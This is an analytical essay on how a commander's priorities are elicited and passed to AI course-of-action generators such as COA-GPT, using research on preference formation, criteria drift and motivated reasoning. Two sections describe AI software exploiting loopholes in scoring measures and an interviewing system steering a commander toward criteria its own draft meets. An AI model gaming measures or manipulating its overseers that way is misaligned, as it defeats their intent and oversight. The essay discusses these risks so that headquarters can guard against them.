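People who judge the output of language models run into a similar problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check such output automatically. Users state their criteria in plain language and grade some of the outputs as good or bad. The tool writes several possible tests for each criterion and keeps those that agree best with the users' grades. The researchers watched nine professionals who used language models in their work try it on 100 outputs from a model asked to pick out names from tweets.

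Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had wanted every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they were willing to accept outputs in which most names were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said.

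People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found it very useful, but people who started this way still revised their criteria as they went on. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading. They doubt more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. They compare this to the courts, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings didn't settle.

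Like these participants, a commander states criteria and then judges what software produces. But nine people working on a borrowed task with nothing at stake are weak evidence about command. Their criteria also mostly concerned details, such as whether a name could include a hashtag. A commander doesn't need to see a plan to know that casualties matter, but may well need to see one to realize that "residents displaced" should include people who leave for a single night.

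Participants who added a criterion had learned something about the task. Those who relaxed one may also have learned something, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model usually produced. Suppose a commander wants no more than 2,000 residents displaced, sees ten plans that all displace more than 4,000, and decides that 4,000 is reasonable. Perhaps no plan can displace fewer, or perhaps the software never searched for one that does. The Army's caution that weights often change during a close look at the options covers both cases, so a headquarters needs rules for telling them apart.

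Refusing to change criteria can lead to bad judgments too. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A commander who keeps to recorded weights just to be consistent would make the same mistake.

### Steadying preferences before the plans arrive

In Carlson and Bond's studies, unprepared students read only a short description of each feature before choosing. Others first saw a list of the forms each feature could take, such as the materials used in backpacks or the amount of nightlife near a resort. The list didn't show which option had which form, and some of the forms matched neither backpack. In the last study, students wrote the list themselves. The table shows how much an irrelevant change affected students' choices with and without this preparation.

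| Study (usable participants) | Irrelevant change | Share choosing | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpacks (68) | Pictures of clouds, then dollar bills | The cheaper backpack | 11% to 47% | 29% to 7% |
| Vacations (204) | Cancel one, then keep one | The average destination | 44% to 64% | 60% to 64% |
| Hotels (105) | Worse hotel absent, then present | The hotel that beat it | 55% to 79% | 82% to 75% |
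| Hotels, own list (169) | Worse hotel absent, then present | The hotel that beat it | 56% to 76% | 58% to 61% |

Each change moved the unprepared students by about 20 points or more. Prepared students moved by only a few points in the vacation study and the last hotel study. In the backpack study they moved 22 points in the opposite direction, but the groups were so small that this could be chance. Carlson and Bond's explanation is that people form likes and dislikes as they read the list and carry them into the choice, so the setting has less influence.

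Steadier choices don't necessarily reflect people's preferences more accurately. With only two hotels to choose from, 82 percent of prepared students chose the favored hotel, compared with 55 percent of unprepared students, so the list itself may have pushed people toward it. Students in both of Carlson and Bond's hotel studies also rated the importance of each feature, and the average ratings were about the same with or without preparation. The studies therefore support showing a commander the possible outcomes before a choice between plans, but they don't show that doing so improves the weights.

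The exercise takes little time or effort. The backpack task took about five minutes, and a staff officer who uses swing weighting already has to describe the worst and best crossings. The officer could add a few results in between and ask the commander to think about each one before giving any points. An experienced commander could also write the list, as the students did in the last study, because that method works for anyone who knows the subject well enough.

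Carlson and Bond cite a 1980 study in which Peter Wright and Mary Ann Kriewall surveyed high school seniors about colleges a year in advance and used the answers to predict where they would apply. The predictions were better for students who had first thought over a list of college features, looked at sample profiles and made a practice choice. So people can state useful preferences long before they act on them, at least with some help. But that help included made-up options, which go beyond a list of outcomes.

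Practice in choosing may itself help commanders form stable preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely, who study how consumers form preferences in unfamiliar markets, found that making a choice stabilized people's preferences, as did choosing repeatedly. A staff officer could invent two crossings at a different river and ask the commander to pick one. If the commander picks the one that ranks second under the stated weights, the officer has found a problem before any real plan is at stake. The invented crossings shouldn't resemble the likely plans, or the commander may start to favor one of those plans.

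### How far to trust recognition

Recognition works best when people have met similar situations before and learned whether their judgments were right. Chess players get both kinds of experience because the board and rules never change and every game has a result. Commanders get much less of either from war. Thunholm points out that real combat is so rare that even experienced officers seldom have expert knowledge of leading it. Although he built his own model on recognition, he warns against exaggerating officers' ability to recognize a situation and immediately think of a good plan.

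Supporters of recognition reply that inexperienced staffs also write worse plans when they compare several options, and that understanding an unfamiliar situation well is what matters. This is a fair objection to the Army's method, but it doesn't remove the need for a standard. It also applies to elicitation, since commanders are likely to have the least settled preferences in unfamiliar situations. In such situations, the staff should not put much trust in the commander's first instinct or first set of weights, and should expect to revise both.

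The evidence for recognition also comes from people who thought of the options themselves, as Klein's chess players did with their good moves. A commander reading a ranked list has not yet thought of a plan, and the top one may seem right because it resembles a familiar plan or because the software put it there. A commander who can picture a sound crossing within minutes has little need for weights, but also less need for the software. The argument against early criteria is therefore weaker when software generates the plans.

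Commanders may also have fewer chances to develop this skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers build it by repeatedly making their own judgments and gradually lose it by deferring to software. They don't test this claim, but it gives headquarters a reason to have commanders occasionally sketch their own plan before they see the software's.

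### What to ask for early

Early answers are most useful as a first draft, and some parts of the draft are firmer than others.

| What the officer asks for | How firm the early answer is | In the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Firm, though people forget many of them at first | Few casualties, an early opening |
| Legal limits | Fixed | No attacks on civilians |
| The commander's own limits | Provisional | No more than 50 casualties |
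| Order of the swings | Fairly firm, if the commander knows the ranges | Casualties, then time |
| Exact trade-offs | A rough guess | One casualty for 1.2 hours |
| Criteria that a plan brings to mind | Usually not available yet | Firm ground on the far bank |

A rough ranking of the criteria can do much to decide between two plans, even without points. Suppose the commander says only that the casualty swing is worth at least as much as the time swing, followed by displacement and then supply. Plan B scores higher than Plan A by 0.4 on casualties, 0.2 on displacement and 0.5 on supply, but lower by 0.5 on time. Plan A can therefore win only if the time swing is worth more than 80 percent of the casualty swing and the other two swings are worth very little. For example, if time and casualties get 100 points each, and displacement and supply get equal points, Plan A wins only if displacement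 and supply get 14 points or fewer each.

Once the staff has scored the plans, the officer can work this out and need only ask whether the commander values time almost as much as casualties and cares very little about the rest. If the officer asks before the commander has seen either plan, the answer can't depend on which plan it would favor. If the order had settled the choice, the officer wouldn't need to ask.

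Criteria that a plan brings to mind need different treatment. Suppose a plan sends the brigade's supply trucks down the only road to the town's hospital. The commander objects that ambulances have to get through, which nobody had mentioned because nobody had pictured the road. The officer can ask Keeney's question, why that is important, and the commander may answer that the residents who stay should still get medical care. The staff can add that end to the list and score every plan on it, including those that go nowhere near the hospital.

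## Giving the criteria to the system that writes the options

After the interview, the staff officer has the commander's four ends, a range and a weight for each, and a list of legal limits. The officer could type all of this into the instructions for the software that will write the plans. The officer could also turn the weights into a formula and have the software search for the plan with the highest score, or leave the weights out and ask for every plan that can't be improved on one end without doing worse on another. The commander would see different plans in each case, even though the priorities are the same.

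### What COA-GPT takes in

COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's planning assistant, works from written instructions. The original version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). The commander types in the mission's objective and a description of the terrain, and the program adds a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. Another version also reads a map image. Standing instructions tell the language model that it is a commander's assistant, give it a few lines of doctrine on forms of attack and defense, and require an order for every friendly unit. Each plan has a name, a summary and a map. The commander picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language.

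The test scenario was also a river crossing, run in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross four bridges, destroy all 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The typed objective set no limit on time or friendly losses. The standing instructions asked for "acceptable" plans, meaning plans that balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, but left the model to decide how to weigh these factors.

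Goecks and Waytowich scripted the commander's feedback so that every version got the same two corrections. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second told the scout unit to hold one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups to go after the enemy's artillery. The software redrew the plans as asked. Goecks and Waytowich interpreted the first correction as the commander wanting to prioritize control of the air, but the model received only the order. A commander who corrects plans this way edits one plan, and the software has to infer whether the reason for the correction applies to the next.

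Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems built for the same scenario, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods, with or without feedback. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because the program gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the earlier systems could adjust throughout the fight.

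The score added 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. This is a weighted sum with equal weights that no commander chose. A unit that crossed and was then lost had a net score of zero, the same as a unit that never crossed. If a commander had doubled the weight on friendly losses, the gap between COA-GPT and the expert, who lost the fewest units and destroyed the most, would have been wider.

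Feedback also seems to have narrowed the range of plans. Scores varied less as the commander's corrections accumulated, and most of the variation came from differences between plans, because the game plays out in much the same way each time. This is weak evidence, since there were only five plans per version and plans with similar scores can still rest on different ideas. But one would expect some narrowing, because each instruction rules something out.

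The Army tried a newer version at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026, during its largest experimental exercise. In an Army article on DVIDS, the US military's news distribution service, program manager Amar Marathe described communicating intent clearly to machines across a dispersed team of soldiers and systems as a major scientific hurdle. The Army's answer so far is an interface, built with the company Hyssos Tech, that lets leaders at several levels direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The article gives no test results. Drawing should help convey intent about places, such as which bank to hold or which road to avoid, but it probably can't express how many casualties a commander would accept to save an hour.

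Subordinate officers also need clear intent, but they share training and experience with the commander. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that mission command, in which leaders state their intent and let subordinates decide how to carry it out, is impossible without the commander's intent. On whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, the paper answers "Yes and No" for several, depending on the machine's role and the context. A captain who reads "cross quickly" knows roughly what the colonel would never do to save an hour, but an officer using software has to write that down.

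### Whether a model follows the trade-off it is given

The officer could also state the weights in words, for example by writing that one casualty is worth 1.2 hours. The best evidence on whether language models follow such a statement comes from medicine. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used written cases in which a patient may or may not need emergency care. A model can miss an emergency or send someone to hospital unnecessarily, and the right balance between these mistakes depends on how bad each one is.

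The researchers asked each model, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient had an emergency and for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). When r is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The researchers could work out the ratio a model was acting on by comparing its recommendations with its probabilities, whether or not anyone had given it a ratio.

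With no stated priority, the ratios differed widely between models, and even between settings of the same model. The researchers also reexamined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only about 48 percent of clear emergencies in an earlier study, with a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, ranked patients by risk well. When it was told that missing an emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, without more false alarms. The researchers conclude that much of the original failure came from an unstated preference against referring people, though they could not reproduce the service exactly.

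They then tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on 18 model configurations and 1,248 case variants. With reasoning on, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction, but by less than instructed, especially at the extremes.

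These models chose between two actions, while a military planner writes whole plans and trades off at least four things at once, so the results may not carry over. They still show that a headquarters shouldn't assume its software applies a stated weight, and they suggest a way to check. The officer could give the software pairs of invented crossings that differ only in casualties and hours, and find the number of hours per casualty at which its choice switches. If the commander said 1.2 and the software switches at four, it is giving each casualty more than three times the weight the commander does. No such check on a military planning tool appears in the public record, and Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security rules keep most evaluations of these tools out of public view.

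Yamin and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The model gives only a probability, and a fixed threshold outside the model turns it into a decision. Clinicians can set the threshold from a sample of cases they have reviewed, which helps because most of the models' probabilities were badly calibrated even when they ranked patients well. In the river crossing, the software would write the plans and someone else would estimate their casualties, hours, displacement and supplies. A short program, or a staff officer with a calculator, would then apply the commander's weights.

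### A score to maximize

The additive model uses the commander's weights to give each plan a single score, so a headquarters could also tell the software to search for the plan with the highest score. This makes the priorities exact, and anyone can check the sum. But it affects the range of plans the commander sees. The invented table below adds three plans to Plans A and B for the crossing and scores all five with the commander's original ranges and weights. Plan C, the unlawful shelling, has already been excluded.

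| Plan | Own casualties | Hours until open | Residents displaced | Days of supply left | Weighted score | Does another plan beat it outright? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast | 40 | 30 | 4,500 | 2 | 0.560 | No |
| B, slower | 20 | 54 | 3,100 | 4 | 0.640 | No |
| D, like B but two hours faster | 22 | 52 | 3,100 | 4 | 0.637 | No |
| E, like A but slightly worse | 42 | 31 | 4,600 | 2 | 0.534 | Yes, A does |
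| F, very cautious | 12 | 70 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.592 | No |

If the screen has room for two plans, the commander sees B and D, which are nearly the same. Software that writes 300 plans could fill a list of ten with versions of B. The commander would then appear to have ten options but have only one, much as when a staff pads its one real option with throwaway plans. The software could avoid this by showing the best plan of each distinct kind, such as the best one at each crossing site.

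B's lead of 0.003 over D is also far smaller than the error in anyone's casualty estimates, so a commander who sees it knows to choose on other grounds. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research on shared decisions between people and machines, recommends that a system leave near-ties to people and show how each ranking follows from the weights and the evidence.

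A weighted score can also hide compromises. Suppose one plan gets full marks on time and zero on casualties, another gets the reverse, and a third gets 0.45 on both. If these are the only criteria and their weights sum to 1, one of the first two plans always scores at least 0.5, so the compromise never ranks first. A commander might well prefer it, because each of the other two scores zero on one criterion. The additive model then doesn't fit the commander's preferences, but nobody would find this out from a list sorted by that model.

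### Every plan that no other plan beats

The table's last column shows the result if the software doesn't combine the criteria. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Plan A dominates Plan E, but no plan dominates any of the other four. Software that returned those four would show the commander a fast plan, a cautious plan and two in between. It would also keep the compromise that a weighted score can't select. The staff would need to specify only the four criteria and which direction is better on each, not weights.

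The drawback is that the list of undominated plans gets long. In the Air Force's July 2025 experiment, two companies' tools wrote about 300 solutions per problem. If 300 plans had random, independent scores on two criteria, about six would be undominated on average. With four criteria, about 47 would be. Real plans would probably leave more, because a plan that does badly on time often does well on safety, and vice versa. Adding a fifth criterion, such as access to the hospital, would make the list even longer.

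No commander will study 47 plans during an operation, so someone has to shorten the list. If the commander does it by eye, they apply unrecorded weights after seeing the plans. If the staff applies the recorded weights, the top plan is the same as before, but the commander can still look at the others. The staff could show B at the top, with A and F beside it and a note of the trade-offs. For example, A opens the crossing 24 hours sooner than B, but with 20 more casualties, 1,400 more people displaced and two fewer days of supply. This seems the better use of the method, though nobody has tested it with commanders.

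### In the Moment

A system could also learn a commander's priorities from the commander's choices. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, runs a program on this called In the Moment, which deals with decisions on which experts disagree and there is no single right answer. DARPA (2022) planned to identify the attributes that guide a person's difficult decisions, and to measure how closely an algorithm matches that person with a score that predicts whether people will trust the algorithm. The first subject was medical triage by small units with few supplies.

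Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and labeled the answers by six attributes, such as fairness, aversion to risk and moral desert (the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others). They could steer a language model toward an attribute with instructions, without examples or further training. A later tool from this line of work, *ALIGN* (2025), lets users compare systems on the same case. In one case, a system not set to favor any attribute treats a thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious, while a system set to favor more deserving patients might not.

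Kitware, which builds some of the systems, has since moved the choice out of the language model. The model scores each option on the attributes, and a separate statistical step turns the scores into a recommendation (Kitware, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, 2026). Yamin and colleagues suggest something similar for thresholds, and a headquarters could do the same with plans.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a slide presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the program's evaluation team, reports a study of 64 people in the military medical field, most of them combat medics. The team measured how much each participant favored their own unit's wounded, judged patients by their responsibility for what had happened, protected themselves, or searched for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they had. Participants then rated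 the decisions of several AI systems. They trusted a system more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variance in trust. When they had to delegate to either a matched or an unmatched system, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

These numbers show that people prefer a system that decides as they do, but not that such a system decides well. A system shouldn't copy one of the measured attributes, favoring one's own unit, because the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to set the order of treatment. A commander's observed habits can break a legal limit just as a stated preference can, so the limits have to be set separately from whatever the system learns.

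The approach would spare a busy commander the swing questions, but it needs a record of past decisions or an hour of practice cases, and it works best when the new problem resembles the old ones. Because it learns from what the commander did, it also picks up the commander's mistakes. British and American scientists ran a related trial in October 2025, setting an AI "lead medic" to match or contradict each participant's priorities. Langford reports in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that participants didn't know they were dealing with AI until afterwards and that the results were still under analysis.

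The program's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends to cybersecurity, aims to delegate decisions without a person in the loop, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware puts the target at 85 percent of decisions delegated, up from 60. Helping a commander choose among plans is a different goal, because a good match with the commander is useful there only if it leaves the commander something to disagree with.

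### What objectives do for the options

So far the criteria have mostly served to sort plans, but Keeney thought they were more useful for creating them. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies that tested this idea on decisions that mattered personally to the participants. The studies examined how well people came up with options unaided and compared prompts that might help. As the title indicates, using objectives led to more and better options. This fits 1998 research by Paul Nutt, cited by Bond and colleagues, which found that using a wider set of criteria led to better decisions in organizations and that firms often considered too few.

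Those studies were about people writing options, and people run out of ideas in a way that software doesn't, so the studies can't show whether objectives improve a language model's plans. There is still good reason to think objectives help, because software told only to seize the far bank has nothing directing it to look for a plan that lets the townspeople stay home. An objective such as avoiding observed fire also leaves the software more options to search than an order to send the scouts to the northern bridge does.

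If a commander's staff has the language model write the objectives too, it may get a poor set. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, Simon and Siebert compared the objectives in six published studies by professional decision analysts, on organizational and policy decisions, with ones from models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. They rated each model's set on nine criteria. Most of the models' objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets left out important objectives, repeated others and included means of achieving objectives even when the instructions said not to.

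Better prompting and an analyst's help improved the sets of criteria, and today's models may do better. But the models' errors matter for the crossing. A list that includes both "seize the high ground" and "few casualties" counts the ridge twice, so a generator that receives it will favor plans that take the ridge. The models also lack information about what this commander wants. Their lists can serve as a checklist at the end of the interview but can't replace it.

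### Plans that fit the measures

A generator given the exact measures and weights can find plans that score well but cause damage the criteria leave out. Suppose Plan B gains six hours by running its heavy vehicles over the town's only water main. Six hours is an eighth of the time range, so the plan's score rises by 0.04, to 0.68, and the formula doesn't count the harm to the water supply. The software can pick this version without any ill intent, because it searches only for a high score.

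A plan can also score well on a measure without doing what the commander intended. If "hours until the crossing opens" means the first vehicle across, a plan can score well by opening a light ferry that cannot carry a tank. If "residents displaced" counts people only at the moment the crossing opens, a plan can displace them an hour later without affecting its score. Staff officers could write such plans too, but they usually know what the commander meant, and they write three plans in the time that software writes hundreds. The more plans the software tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a gap between the measure and the commander's intent.

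This danger grows with each objective the commander forgets to mention. Students in the studies by Bond and colleagues missed about half of the objectives that mattered to them. If a commander does no better, the software sacrifices the missing objectives wherever doing so improves the score. Written instructions carry a similar risk, though a capable model may fill some gaps with common sense, as a captain would. Asking for every undominated plan reduces the problem slightly, because a few plans that protect an unstated objective, such as sparing the water main, may remain on the list.

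This is all inferred from how searches for a high score behave. COA-GPT's published tests didn't measure this effect, and the losses in those tests can't be attributed to it because the published instructions to the model didn't include the scoring rule.

If the software that writes a plan also estimates its casualties, choosing the highest-scoring of 300 plans tends to favor those whose casualty estimates are too low. COA-GPT runs its own simulations and reports the results after the commander approves a plan, too late to help the commander choose. A staff that cared about the 0.08 difference between Plan B and Plan A would want someone other than the system that wrote the plans to produce the estimates before the decision.

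### Who asks the questions

The same software could run the interview. It is always available, it can repeat questions as often as needed, and a commander may tell it things that would be awkward to tell a subordinate. Yamin and colleagues want systems that haven't been given priorities to ask for them before recommending anything. But the software would then choose what to ask about. If it asks about hours, fuel, ammunition and enemy losses because its simulation can calculate those, the commander will spend the interview thinking about them. If it asks three questions about time and one about residents, time will probably get more weight, because people give a criterion more weight when it is split into more parts.

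This worry is older than language models. In 2003 the marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray studied a commercial version of it, the choice of which attributes an online recommendation tool asks shoppers about. A headquarters has more at stake than a shopper, and the commander is less able to look elsewhere. In Carlson and Bond's backpack study, pictures in the corners of a page changed what unprepared students chose, which suggests that the influence need not be deliberate or even noticeable.

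The problem gets worse when the same software asks the questions and writes the plans. Software that has already drafted a plan could ask about criteria the draft meets well, even if nobody designed it to. The commander would then state priorities that fit the draft and feel well understood on seeing the plan. A test like In the Moment's would record a close match and high trust. Whether planning software does this is unknown.

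Separating the jobs is a reasonable precaution, and researchers already do it for their own purposes. Yamin and colleagues asked about probabilities and requested decisions in separate conversations, so that neither could affect the other. DARPA's In the Moment program goes further by assigning the jobs to different organizations. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were chosen to measure human decision-makers, Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms, and CACI to run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

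A brigade can't hire five contractors to ask the questions, but a staff officer can ask them before anyone starts the software. The officer's own opinions will affect the questions, and a fires officer will ask more about artillery, so a fixed list of headings helps. If the headquarters is short of people, a second program with no access to the plans could ask instead. This keeps the plans from influencing the questions, but if both programs run on the same model, they may share blind spots, and the generator would then leave out the same criteria the interviewer missed. Using a different model, or having a person read the questions first, would be safer.

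### What to hold back from the software

People who train machine learning systems hold back some of their data to check whether the system has learned the task or only memorized the examples. A headquarters could similarly give the generator only some of its criteria and judge the plans on all of them, so that the generator can't tailor its plans to the criteria it wasn't given.

The drawback of withholding a criterion is that the software can't aim for it. If the software has no information about the residents, all 300 plans may empty half the town, and scoring them afterwards won't produce one that doesn't. The additive model limits this loss. Software that finds the best plan on the remaining criteria does at least as well on those as the true best plan, so it can fall short only on the withheld one. As long as results stay within their ranges, the loss can't exceed that criterion's weight.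 For the crossing, the loss is at most 0.08 if supply is withheld, 0.20 if displacement is withheld, and 0.40 if casualties are withheld, which would defeat the purpose.

The criteria that do the least harm when withheld are the ones that matter least, so they are also the weakest checks on the plans. Withholding the weights works better. The software can look for plans that are fast, safe, easy on the residents and light on supplies without being given the commander's weights, and this should produce a wider range of plans. The commander would never choose some of them, but little time is lost because the software writes each plan in seconds. The staff then applies the weights.

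The exact measures are also worth withholding from the software. The officer could tell it to keep people in their homes without revealing that the staff counts anyone away for more than one night. The software can still work toward the goal, but a loophole in the measure is harder to find. The instructions should include legal limits so that the software doesn't waste effort on unlawful options, and a lawyer should check the options afterwards because the software may not follow those limits.

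A stricter headquarters could compare two batches of plans, one written with every criterion and one with displacement left out. If the plans written with the displacement criterion show fewer people displaced only because they schedule the evacuation an hour after the crossing opens, the staff has found a fault in the measure. The comparison doubles the staff's reading, and a commander under fire won't have time for it, so it suits exercises and the early planning of large operations.

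Withholding a criterion from the software becomes harder once the commander starts giving feedback. If the commander rejects three plans because they empty the town, the software will take the residents into account in the next plans. The commander usually wants this, but the staff can no longer use displacement as an independent check. They would have to choose another criterion, such as the water supply, before asking for more plans.

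## Whether fixed criteria stop people justifying a favored plan

Suppose the software ranks Plan A, the fast crossing, first. The commander reads the software's explanation and likes the plan. The staff then scores both plans with the weights the commander set beforehand, and Plan B, the slower crossing, wins by 0.64 to 0.56. In the commander's own points (100 for casualties, 80 for time, 50 for displacement and 20 for supply), that is 160 to 140. Anyone who still wants Plan A has to make up the 20-point difference.

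### How Plan A could win anyway

| Way of justifying Plan A | What would bring it level with Plan B | What the commander's earlier record does |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the criteria | Raise the time swing from 80 points to 120 | Blocks it, if the staff keeps using the recorded weights |
| Add a criterion | Give 20 points to something on which Plan A scores 1 and Plan B scores 0 | Exposes it |
| Drop criteria | Leave out displacement and supply | Exposes it |
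| Redefine a measure | Count only 1,700 of Plan A's 4,500 displaced residents, and all of Plan B's 3,100 | Exposes it if the record defines the measure, and otherwise leaves it open |
| Bend an estimate | Cut Plan A's casualties from 40 to 30 | Leaves it open |
| Claim an exception | Nothing, because the commander sets the scores aside | Exposes it |

Reweighting is the hardest of these to do quietly. To favor Plan A, the commander would have to value time above casualties after putting casualties first, and the staff has both numbers on paper. Adding a criterion is much easier. "Surprise", for example, would need no more weight than supply, the lowest-weighted criterion on the list. The staff can tell from the record that the commander added it late, but not whether the commander did so to help Plan A. People forget about half of their objectives, so some late additions are sincere.

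Redefining a criterion can look like clarifying it. If the criterion is recorded only as "residents displaced", a staff officer might suggest counting only people who spend more than one night away from home. Suppose 3,000 of the residents displaced under Plan A could return the next morning, but none of those displaced under Plan B could. Under the new definition, which many people would find reasonable, Plan A wins by 0.646 to 0.640.

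The staff can still justify a favored plan by changing an estimate, even if the weights and ranges stay exactly as the commander approved them. If the staff lowers its estimate of Plan A's casualties from 40 to 28, the plan's value on that criterion rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and its total rises to about 0.66, just above Plan B's. Fixed weights even make this easier, because they let the staff calculate how far to move the estimate.

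Commanders who claim an exception accept that Plan B scores higher but choose Plan A, arguing that this crossing is unusual. They may do this, and the Army doesn't require them to explain. If their priorities were recorded beforehand, the staff can at least see that the choice went against those priorities.

### Committing before the choice

The idea that early criteria prevent rationalization rests partly on experiments about hiring. In 2004 the psychologists Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley reported that people who preferred a male applicant for a job tended to cite education when he had more education, and experience when he had more experience. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found something similar in 2005 for stereotypically male jobs, such as police chief. Their evaluators didn't see a man as tougher or better at communicating than a woman with the same description,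 but they treated whichever of these strengths he had as more important to the job.

In another of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, the discrimination disappeared among evaluators who committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. This is the closest precedent for asking a commander for criteria before options are generated. Once the evaluators had settled an ambiguous standard, they couldn't shape it around a favorite.

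The precedent is weaker than it looks because the original findings did not replicate, and several reversed. About 15 years later, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the main hiring experiments with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science*. Male evaluators now favored female candidates, female evaluators had no consistent preference, and a candidate's sex had no overall effect on the criteria people chose. The 2005 experiments had small samples, so the first results may have been flukes. Attitudes may also have changed, or participants may have guessed what the study was about. Evaluators who had taken part in similar studies before were more likely to favor women.

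The new study didn't retest the commitment experiment, which seems never to have been directly replicated. If evaluators no longer bend criteria against women, though, a similar test would have little bias for commitment to remove. The new study slightly supports the general idea that people may adjust a standard toward whichever candidate they favor, and that confidence in their own objectivity doesn't prevent it. Participants who considered themselves highly objective still chose criteria that favored one sex, though this time it was women.

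Better evidence comes from a study of how people judge research. In the last experiment of *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), participants read about studies comparing children in day care with children at home. Some of the studies had assigned children to day care or home at random, while others had used statistical matching to compare similar children. Before learning any results, some participants had to say which method they considered more valid.

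Participants who hadn't committed to a method tended to reject the methods of studies whose results contradicted their beliefs about day care. Those who had committed did not show this tendency, and they changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Ebersole registered the prediction in advance and used a large sample, so this is stronger evidence than the 2005 experiment. Choosing a research method before seeing the results is also much like choosing criteria before seeing the plans.

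Tierney and colleagues then reanalyzed the data to separate what people believed from what they wanted. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope the research would favor day care. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people judged the evidence by their hopes. In the new data they judged it by their beliefs, so they showed no wishful thinking that committing to criteria could reduce.

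A commander who has seen fast crossings succeed may believe that speed saves lives, favor Plan A, and judge the evidence accordingly. Ebersole's result suggests that setting criteria early would help in that case. Another commander may favor Plan A because the division's commander admires boldness, and the experiment doesn't show whether committing to criteria early restrains that kind of motive.

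### The question next to the one people answered

If commitment works, it may work only on the exact question a person has answered. In the working paper *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, economists Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested this on political opinions with about 2,000 Americans. Each participant considered five of nine issues, including climate change, taxes and policing. For each issue, they first guessed a relevant fact, such as how many of the last 20 years NASA ranked among the hottest on record.

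The researchers then randomly split participants into three groups for that issue. A control group just gave its opinion on a five-point scale. An information group learned the true figure, which for NASA's records was 19, then gave its opinion. A hypothetical group said what its opinion would be if the figure were 19, and did the same for two other figures, without learning which was true.

People in the hypothetical group claimed to be quite open-minded, and their answers differed clearly from the control group's. But the opinions of people who learned that the figure was true were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had learned nothing. The gap was largest when the fact was unwelcome to the participant's political side, as one would expect from motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting welcome information easily and looking for flaws in the rest. The pattern held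 when the nine issues were combined and was statistically significant on five of them individually.

At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true figures and gave its actual opinions on two related questions per issue, such as whether climate change is happening and whether the government should take strong action against it. Each participant had answered only one of the two hypothetically. On that question, participants mostly did what they had said they would, and little or no motivated reasoning remained. On the other, they showed almost as much as people who had never committed to anything. A week later, some motivated reasoning had returned on the question they had answered in advance, though there was still less than on the other.

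The experiment has some weaknesses as a guide to commanders. Participants considered three figures on successive pages, which may have prompted them to vary their answers more and so overstate their open-mindedness. Those who later stuck to their earlier answers may have done so to look consistent, not because the fact persuaded them more. People also hold political opinions partly out of loyalty to a side, which matters less in choosing a crossing site.

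Still, the result fits the crossing well. A commander's weights commit them to more than a single hypothetical answer does, because the weights cover every possible pair of plans on the four criteria. They do not cover a fifth criterion, a new definition or a casualty estimate. If the commander behaves like the participants, they will still want to justify Plan A and will use one of these to do it. This is an inference, since the participants had no estimates to adjust.

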